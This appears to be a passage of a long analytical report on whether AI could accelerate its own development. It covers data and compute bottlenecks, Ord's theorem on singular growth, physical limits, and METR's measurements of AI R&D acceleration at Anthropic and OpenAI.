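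They tested the approach on a transformer design question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle, and got the accepted answer with a handful of billion-parameter runs. This kind of patient search should suit AI researchers well. But the team knew the answer in advance, and one of its two ways of extrapolating the results pointed to the wrong design at larger sizes. The method also fails when the training data changes. As *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) notes, only larger experiments can confirm that a small-scale result carries over. Small experiments can therefore let researchers learn much more from a fixed supply of chips, but nobody has shown that they can replace large ones altogether.

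### Training data and slow feedback

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress. In mathematics and programming, AI can make its own training material because a computer can check the answers. Checking an answer is usually easier than finding one, so a model can train on its successful attempts, which are better than its average work, and no person has to write them.

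Other fields give slower feedback. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and feedback in business can take even longer. In Transformer's report on the dispute, former GovAI researcher Tom Reed asks how anyone could train an AI to run a company successfully for decades when people can't predict how to do it themselves.

Reed thinks data will slow AI research too, because so much of the necessary skill isn't written down. For example, even if every employee at the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he would expect the first months of recordings to be inadequate and AI developers to need more time to learn how to use them. Such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

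Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) answers that AI could first master AI research, as in scenarios like *AI 2027*, and then invent a learning method that needs as little data as a person does. It would then not need millions of examples to learn each job. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but AlphaZero's training method can produce a network that masters either game. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that such efficient learning is possible but does not show that AI will find an equally good method soon.

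Forethought expects two delays. Companies now improve their data largely by using human experts and software that people have built. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to construct better examples from scratch. It will also have to learn to use its own inventions without the millions of human-written tutorials, discussions and programs that explain today's methods. AI could write such material itself, but this takes computing power, and models often learn less well from AI-written text than from human text.

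Forethought thinks these delays would lengthen every step without stopping the acceleration. If three generations would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. This holds only if the proportional delay stays the same. If good data instead became scarcer as AI moved further beyond human knowledge, the three generations might take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long as they otherwise would. Each would then take 18 months, and the acceleration would disappear. There is some evidence against so steep an increase, since companies have used near-expert data for some time and progress may not have slowed. Forethought is less confident about the period before AI can match human researchers, when companies may need training data for most parts of a complicated job, including judging which ideas to pursue.

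Ho and Whitfill also wanted to know how much past progress came from better data, because a large share would make an explosion on fixed hardware look less likely. Patel and J. Han tried to measure this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training model designs from different years on public data sets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient.

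The figures come from small models on fairly easy tests, where careful selection of data probably matters most and many improvements in design have little effect. Most of the data sets were selected from the same collection of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed collection only to a limited extent. However, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt notes that automated researchers could make much of this kind of progress by trying different selections and keeping the best. The finding makes the supply of data more important, but it does not show that AI would be bad at improving that supply.

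### Acceleration in only part of AI

A shortage of data in biology or business would not necessarily stop the loop, because the loop needs only AI that is good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce economic output. In their model, only narrow capabilities feed back into research.

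They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. AI might solve old problems in mathematics and find new materials by computation, while messier fields changed little. But the acceleration might not stay narrow, because an AI that was only trying to raise its score on research tests could discover the efficient learning method that Forethought expects, and then apply it to everything else.

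Growth can also stall within AI research. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement brings training to only 1.98 times its original efficiency. An observer might see real acceleration during the first improvement and expect it to continue, but it would be one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

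They expect the largest spurts where AI can test its ideas with few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model. After a spurt slows, progress could speed up again if AI started improving the neglected part. Several spurts in a row could look much like one long acceleration, but a single spurt is weak evidence that another will follow.

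### Work that only people can do

Research also slows down if AI can take over only some of researchers' tasks. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, of the evaluation organisation METR, worked out in July what this implies for research. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI had not helped with their other work, and that they divide their time sensibly between the two.

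If people did the same mix of work as before, coding eight times as fast would raise their output only 1.8-fold. But the mix must have changed, because if every unit of research required a fixed amount of code, even infinitely fast coding would only double both research and code. An eightfold rise in code suggests that researchers found valuable uses for much more of it.

Kwa's simplest formula gives a gain of 8 to the power 0.5, or 2.83, and this hardly changes with σ. If code and other work are complements, researchers move time away from coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for code output to rise eightfold. With σ at 0.5, they code 23 times as fast but spend only 17 percent of their time on it. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. They code about five times as fast for 83 percent of their time when σ is 2.

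Research also needs computing power, so making researchers faster speeds up research by a smaller factor. To estimate that factor, Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt that raises the gain in labour to the power 0.55. The last column of the table applies the formula to each case.

| Assumption about the code | Gain in a researcher's output | Gain in the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Complement to other work (σ = 0.5) | 2.75 | 1.74 |
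| In between (σ = 1) | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| Substitute for other work (σ = 2) | 2.91 | 1.80 |
| AI speeds up routine code more than important code | 2.3 to 2.7 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| The same, and AI's code is also 1.83 times as long-winded | 1.8 to 2.1 | 1.4 to 1.5 |

The 1.83 comes from a small METR experiment with much older models, so it is very uncertain. The gain would be smaller still if researchers now produce a lot of barely useful code, perhaps because working with AI is fun. It would be larger if AI also helps with tasks other than coding. Kwa's central estimate is that researchers get about 2.5 times as much done, though he says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. In April, Anthropic had put the overall acceleration "well short of" a doubling, and said it came mainly from engineering rather than research judgment. That estimate is consistent with most of the table,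 so code output may have risen eightfold while the pace of research rose only modestly.

This bottleneck could loosen as AI takes over more kinds of work. If people must still do half of a project at their old speed, the whole project can go at most twice as fast, but if their share falls to a twentieth, it can go up to 20 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves, so the outcome depends on how quickly it shrinks. The model leaves out limits on computing power for experiments.

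There is some sign that the share is shrinking even for judgment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. But choosing a better next step is only part of research judgment, and success at it is little evidence that AI could choose a good direction for a year's work.

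### Buying more compute and data

The limits discussed so far are tightest when a company's resources are fixed. But better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. This economic loop can ease the shortages that would stall a loop based on software alone.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of the loops add up, and acceleration requires a total above 1. For example, if the research loop has a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops have a combined strength of 0.5, neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could because their total is 1.1. One of the economic loops doesn't require better algorithms, because a company can improve its AI by spending its revenue on a larger training run.

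Part of this is already happening. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year and the world's supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Kwa estimates that tripling computing power raises research input about 1.6-fold, even if researchers become no more productive. But companies still pay for much of their expansion with outside investment, so chip purchases today partly reflect what investors expect AI to earn later.

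The economic loop is slower than the software loop because a company has to find the money and then wait, possibly for years, for chips and data centres. Local opposition can add to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

The money could also run out. If the supply of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, spending has to grow 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, an industry that spent 1 percent of the world's output would need all of it within six years. Growth in chip supply would have to slow well before then unless AI made the world economy grow far faster than it ever has, which would require new factories, power stations and mines.

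## Whether growth could keep accelerating without limit

In the standard growth model, efficiency becomes infinite after about 15 years if r is 1.2. The model assumes that each improvement immediately helps with the next one. In practice, a company has to train a new system or build a new chip before it benefits from many of its discoveries. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines how this delay affects the growth curve.

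### Infinitely many doublings in four years

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) presents one of the earliest models of this kind. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and Solomonoff reasoned that it would halve every two years once there were as many AI computer scientists as human ones. The same money would then buy more AI scientists, who would cut the cost faster still. With constant yearly spending, the equations reached infinity after 4.6, 11 or 21.5 years, depending on the amount.

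Solomonoff favoured the 11-year case but did not take the infinity literally, since infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer apply. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high" and predicted at least a hundredfold increase over those 11 years.

In Ord's simpler version, doublings of computer speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. But the eleventh doubling would take 17 hours and the twentieth only two minutes, in which AI would have to design a faster chip, manufacture it and put it to use. If every doubling took at least a day, only a limited number would fit into the four years, and computer speed would still be finite at the end.

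### Ord's theorem

Let T₁ be the generation time, or length, of the first trip round the feedback loop, T₂ that of the second and so on, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂ and so on be the amounts of ability gained on each trip. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows beyond every limit.

The first condition means that infinitely many trips finish before some date. The second means that the gains from those trips add up to infinity. Meeting one condition, however well, cannot make up for failing the other.

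Suppose each round of self-improvement takes three months and adds the square of the system's current ability. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first year, and passes three million three months later. It never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds happen before any date and each adds a finite amount. In a continuous version of the same model, ability becomes infinite after three months, by which time it has only doubled in the step-by-step version.

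Each generation must also be enough shorter than the last for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. The third and fourth generations together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight and every later group twice the size of the one before. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many generations fit into ten years.

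A singular process can still be slow. Ord compares two extreme cases to show how sharp the dividing line is. In the first, the generation times shrink as 1/n, as in the example above, and each trip multiplies ability by 2 to the power of its current level. In the second, they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, but the nth trip adds only 1/n. Only the second is singular. But if both start at an ability of 1 with a first trip of one year, the first reaches a 620-digit number in just over two years, while the second takes a century to grow about 500-fold and then becomes infinite seven months later.

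In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential is singular, meaning it reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord argues that when improvement comes in steps, growth is normally faster than exponential but not singular.

Training time also affects forecasts of more limited growth. Chan and colleagues calculated that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. By then, efficiency would be doubling every two weeks, but training a leading model now takes about three months. The acceleration would probably take longer than they calculated unless training runs became much shorter.

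### How short a cycle could get

AI research has many feedback loops of very different lengths. In Ord's examples, a loop takes decades for a successor to the machines that print today's best chips, months for a better initial training method, and seconds for a change in scaffolding. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly unless the model changes too.

Hardware progress is slow partly because chips take time to make. According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. New factories take years to build.

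For software, the main delay is the training run. Epoch AI estimates that training times for leading language models have grown about 40% a year since 2020. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a company could do better by waiting for improved chips and methods. If the trend continues, companies would reach that limit around 2027. The limit is uncertain, since *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* found that past runs do not support the theory behind it.

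Companies can choose shorter training runs, however. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that when training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. Forethought's central guess is that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Using one more doubling to shorten training runs raises that to six, which makes the acceleration about 20 percent slower but does not stop it.

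Retraining causes a longer delay if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's models, software efficiency becomes infinite five months after full automation if new methods take effect immediately, and after 16 months if the AI needs retraining and the first run takes 100 days. If the first run takes 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the five months.

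These models still reach infinity because training times can shrink without limit in them. Halving a three-month run six times would reduce it to about a day and a half, and six more halvings would reduce it to half an hour. Forethought itself warns that the delay could be much longer if companies cannot spread the training over enough chips. A training run consists of many small adjustments made one after another, so extra chips help only up to a point.

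Other pressures could shorten or lengthen training. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, one speaker says that developers do not want to wait six months before they can start preparing a model for customers. But the blogger Sean Goedecke suggests that training could take longer, because each practice attempt takes longer as models take on harder tasks. He adds that progress does not seem to have slowed much so far.

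*Beliefs and position mid 2026* argues that current models produce text at about 100 times human speed but acquire deep new skills only as fast as companies release new models, which takes weeks to months. If so, AI systems doing research would not learn proportionally faster just because they think faster, unless someone invented a better way for them to learn.

### From one exponential to a faster one

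Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. If they have a minimum, and each generation improves ability by the same percentage, he expects growth to start as an exponential at the pace of human research. As AI took over the work, generations would get shorter and growth would become super-exponential. Once generations could not get any shorter, growth would be exponential again but much faster, and it would finally level off near some ceiling.

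Suppose each round of self-improvement raises efficiency by 50 percent. The first round takes a year, and each later round is 10 percent shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The table compares this with the same process without a minimum.

| Time since the start | Length of a trip | Efficiency with the minimum | Efficiency without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 11 months | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
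| 9 years 2 months | about 1 month | about 17,000 times | about 17,000 times |
| 10 years | 1 month, or zero without the minimum | about 650,000 times | infinite |

The two processes are identical for more than nine years. The process with a minimum then stops accelerating, but its efficiency keeps growing about 130-fold a year, compared with 1.5-fold in the first year.

The minimum generation time ends the acceleration only because each trip brings the same percentage gain. If the percentage gain rose with each trip, growth would remain super-exponential even with a fixed generation time, as in the example that reached three million. If each trip added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear. Ord finds a constant percentage quite plausible, but he does not derive it from data, and diminishing returns to research could shrink the gains.

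### How high the ceiling could be

Ord describes several limits that could stop an intelligence explosion short of perfect intelligence. Silicon chips may be far less efficient than physics allows, and neural networks may be a poor way to use them. Training data leaves out much of what people know but never put into words. Limitations in the first AI could also stall the process early. Two explosions might therefore end at very different levels. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts, and it could not reliably predict chaotic systems.

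Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) roughly estimates the physical limits on AI progress. It puts a person's lifetime learning at about 10^24 calculations and assumes that training a future leading AI takes 10^29. If each calculation is equally useful in both, AI training could become 100,000 times more efficient before it matched the efficiency of human learning.

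The brain is probably not the limit either. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and the brain could only evolve into something a living body could support. Forethought guesses that these factors leave room for a further 10,000-fold to 10-billion-fold improvement. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a highly uncertain estimate of the total improvement, from a millionfold to ten thousand trillionfold, with a trillionfold in the middle.

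Hardware also leaves room for growth. Forethought estimates that chips could do about a million times more calculations with the same energy before reaching a basic physical limit on ordinary computing. Solar power on Earth could supply AI with about 300,000 times the energy it used in early 2025.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that recent jumps in AI ability, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each took about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. At that rate, a trillionfold gain in efficiency would produce four such jumps, rather than an AI a trillion times as intelligent. But if the first AI was already as good as the best human researchers, four more jumps could still take it far beyond them.

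A trillionfold gain could also happen quickly. It takes about 40 doublings, which at one a month would take a little over three years. Davidson and colleagues suggest that effective compute might in theory double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. At that speed, 40 doublings would take about six weeks. In both cases the doubling time is constant, so growth is exponential rather than super-exponential and would not become infinite in a finite time.

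Even if growth cannot continue without limit, an explosion could still be fast and dangerous. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord warned that even a temporary burst, with five years of progress in one year, could skip the smaller failures that normally lead people to make a new technology safer.

### What a geometric rate could mean for intelligence

The choice of scale matters here too, as it did for chess programs. An AI's ability could grow super-exponentially on one scale but only exponentially on the logarithm of that scale.

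Whether growth is singular depends less on this choice. If a quantity grows beyond every limit before some date, so does its logarithm. People who disagree about which of the two to use can therefore agree on whether growth is singular. But this does not hold for every pair of scales, because some scales have a maximum.

Suppose an AI gets 90 percent of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month. It fails one task in 10 at first, one in 20 after five months, and one in 100 after nine. After ten months it never fails, so the average number of tasks between failures is infinite. That measure reaches a singularity even though the AI's accuracy has risen at a constant rate and its abilities are still finite.

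Ord sees the same problem with METR's time horizon, a measure of task length. An infinite horizon might mean only that the AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test. Such an AI could still be worse than people at learning on the job or having original ideas.

Efficiency can also grow faster than general intelligence. With unlimited computing power, an AI might master every task with a checkable answer and still be poor at work that is hard to grade. Reed (2026) similarly argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence.

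"Learning at a geometric rate" therefore has a clear meaning for things people can count, such as how many AI researchers a company can run or how much computing power a fixed level of ability requires, but not for intelligence as a whole. Progress can also be measured by how long human researchers would have taken to make it. If AI makes ten years of human progress in one year, the speed-up is tenfold however intelligence is measured, because the comparison uses only time. But once AI does most of the research, nobody can observe how quickly people would have progressed without it.

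### Whether anyone could see it coming

A few months of accelerating growth are not enough to show whether it will lead to a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure that rises by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow about 310-fold in a year but would never reach a singularity. Under the standard model, the rising growth rate would wrongly imply one.

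The same problem affects estimates of whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Ord accepts that a loop strength above 1 is evidence for an explosion and a strength below 1 is evidence against it. But each estimate covers only a short stretch of the curve, and returns could improve or worsen later.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether the loop will accelerate at all. It gives the conditions for singular growth, but not the likelihood that AI will meet them. In the interview, Ord finds an explosion credible but thinks self-improvement probably won't cause one, partly because AI had not yet shown that it could choose important research problems or invent new designs. His view is a judgment about AI's abilities in mid-2026 and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

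Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. These reports would show whether one of the main limits on the speed of an explosion was weakening, though falling times would not prove that an explosion was under way.

Public release dates are a poor measure of how quickly one AI model helps to build the next. *AI Releases Are Accelerating...Even More?* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 in February, April and May 2026. But a company can develop several models at once, so the gap between two releases may be much shorter than the time it took to build either one. The dates also don't show whether the earlier model helped to build the later one.

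## What has been measured so far at AI companies

The most advanced AI models are still unreleased, so the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI development has to come from inside the companies. The most detailed account so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI is probably the main reason.

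### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. They saw training compute, code output, spending on AI agents, measures of algorithmic efficiency, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

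Most of the METR team thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The team had reason to expect a smaller speedup, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power. A clear acceleration would therefore probably require remarkable growth in some other input.

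The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. These internal models make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at public models could still argue this. A slightly earlier estimate, published by Anthropic with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 instead of 1.9.

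METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It roughly guesses that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, and other causes added the remaining 0.2. The 1.7 figure is close to the top of the range that Kwa derived from Anthropic's code output in July. METR thinks the other causes played a large part in late 2025, so AI's contribution seems to have grown during the year.

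METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments, and found no evidence of one that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence available on the dispute over bottlenecks, but METR is not confident in it because its view of the different limits changed several times as it received more detailed information.

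### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's report that was not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also refused a few requests for data. METR could still publish its conclusions freely, but it admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

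Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is helping. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

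Anthropic's earlier public statements seem to have understated its progress, though one might expect a company about to sell shares to exaggerate it. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy.

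The index is a bigger problem than the company's motives. It covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, so progress on messier work could be slower. But METR notes that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effect on the real world.

The earlier rate may also have been unusually low. Suppose a company's score rose by 10 points a year during a slow period and has risen by 19 points a year since. Its pace has nearly doubled, but if 14 points a year was normal, the new pace is only about 1.4 times normal. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, which is easier than leading.

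OpenAI's figures give some support to this explanation. On its internal version of the Epoch index, OpenAI has measured progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 percent faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two periods overlap, which hides part of any recent acceleration, but the difference would probably be larger if AI had doubled the pace of research at every leading company.

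Progress can also speed up for reasons other than automated research. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI tested four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They brought a one-time jump in performance, followed by improvement two to three times as fast as before. OpenAI released the first of them in 2024, when AI could do little AI research, so a new training method can produce an acceleration as large as the one METR measured.

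Higher spending is another possible cause of the recent acceleration. Naam cites Garicano and Imas, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. This is compatible with METR's finding, which rules out only training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data, experiments or running AI agents. If most of the extra money went on agents, the acceleration explained by spending would also be explained by AI.

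### Why staff reports of twelvefold productivity are weak evidence

Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had estimated about half that.

METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. METR had made similar criticisms in its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR said the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and pointed to its own research showing how badly people answer such questions.

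In the first half of 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that tasks took about 20 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

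The slowdown is weak evidence about today's AI, which is far better. The misjudgment is more relevant, because a better model doesn't make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without it.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, whom it paid $50 an hour. By then, some developers were so used to AI that they did not want to work without it. Some stayed away, and others withheld the tasks on which AI helped them most, which made the sample unrepresentative. METR concluded that the new data were unreliable and redesigned the study. The missing developers and tasks probably made AI look less useful than it was, so a small measured gain would not have shown that the real gain was small.

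Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up work can overstate the value it adds. In a 2026 survey, METR asked separately how much faster AI made people and how much more valuable it made their output. The answers can differ because AI makes it easy to do things people would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who used to draw one chart by hand might now produce ten in the same time. If the other nine are barely useful, the researcher is making charts ten times as fast but has gained little.

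"Productivity" is also vague. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that Anthropic's earlier report of a fourfold gain, taken literally, means the company would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but technical employees who each did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood considers that very unlikely. By the same standard, a claim of a twelvefold gain would be extraordinary.

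Asking people what they would give up may produce less exaggerated answers. OpenAI asked research staff what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. If a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without them. The question was hypothetical, and staff didn't have to give anything up, but the result is much closer to METR's estimate than to twelvefold.

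### How much of the work AI does

The share of work that AI completes with only high-level supervision has risen faster than the pace of progress, reaching 26 percent at Anthropic by August. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the true gain. METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

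That assistance is uneven, according to OpenAI's data. In October its agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

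People still mostly choose what to work on. Researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers responsible for initial training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea came from a person but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

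In October, each OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But these figures measure effort, which may produce very little. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports a figure closer to output, the number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August. OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

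### Improving a training program that people have already improved

Anthropic has an internal test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The test is useful for comparing models, but code that can be made 52 times as fast must have been very inefficient to begin with, and a leading company's real training code has far less room for improvement.

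METR ran a harder test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models a version that people had already optimised heavily. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000 for computing power and the AI itself.

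Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1 percent faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5 percent faster. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500, for each 1 percent gain, so a 1.5 percent gain would have cost about $3,750 in human labour.

From this comparison, METR calculates an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The models could find cheap improvements but soon ran out, while people could keep finding more. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the AI's ideas usable but found many of them unoriginal.

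This is better evidence than a benchmark score because it tests whether AI can continue where human experts left off, which a runaway requires. However, the six models tested are now at least a generation behind the best ones, and the figure for human cost comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI's estimate. It also tested AI working alone, whereas Anthropic's speed-up came mostly from people working with AI.

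### Long tasks on paper and in practice

The best-known measure of AI working alone is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on software and reasoning tasks and recorded which of them AI models could finish. Models succeeded at almost all tasks that took people a few minutes and failed at most of those that took hours.

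In November 2026 METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best model's was about an hour.

Single estimates are very imprecise because few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. Timothy Lee, in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), cites a model whose horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are too tidy. A computer can score all of them, none requires working with other agents, and mistakes have severe consequences in only a few. Witkin also thinks the people whose completion times set the scale were too few and too similar. He concludes that the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI could replace most knowledge workers.

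That goes too far, since a trend across many models is more reliable than any one estimate. But data from inside the companies support the complaint that benchmark tasks are too tidy. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

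The gap is smaller when measured at 50 percent success instead of 80 percent. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50 percent horizon on real work is probably around two hours. That is roughly a tenth of METR's longest, compared with a thirtieth at 80 percent. Some of the remaining gap arises because METR's times come from skilled people new to the code, and an expert who knows it well can be several times faster.

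Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate. The gap would hardly matter if success on real tasks grew as quickly as success on benchmarks. Naam argues that success on real tasks has not kept pace, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would imply. This is the most serious evidence against using benchmark trends to forecast automated research, though it covers only four months at one company, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved.

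### What forecasters expected

Most forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up than METR found. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, whose work informed Kwa's estimate, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted a twofold speed-up of companies' research around early 2028, when models might complete tasks that take a person six months.

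The speed-up arrived more than a year earlier than forecast, with models less capable than the forecast said would be needed. These models can complete tasks that take about a day. AI apparently doesn't have to carry out long projects alone to double the pace of research, because many short tasks, each supervised by a researcher, can have the same effect.

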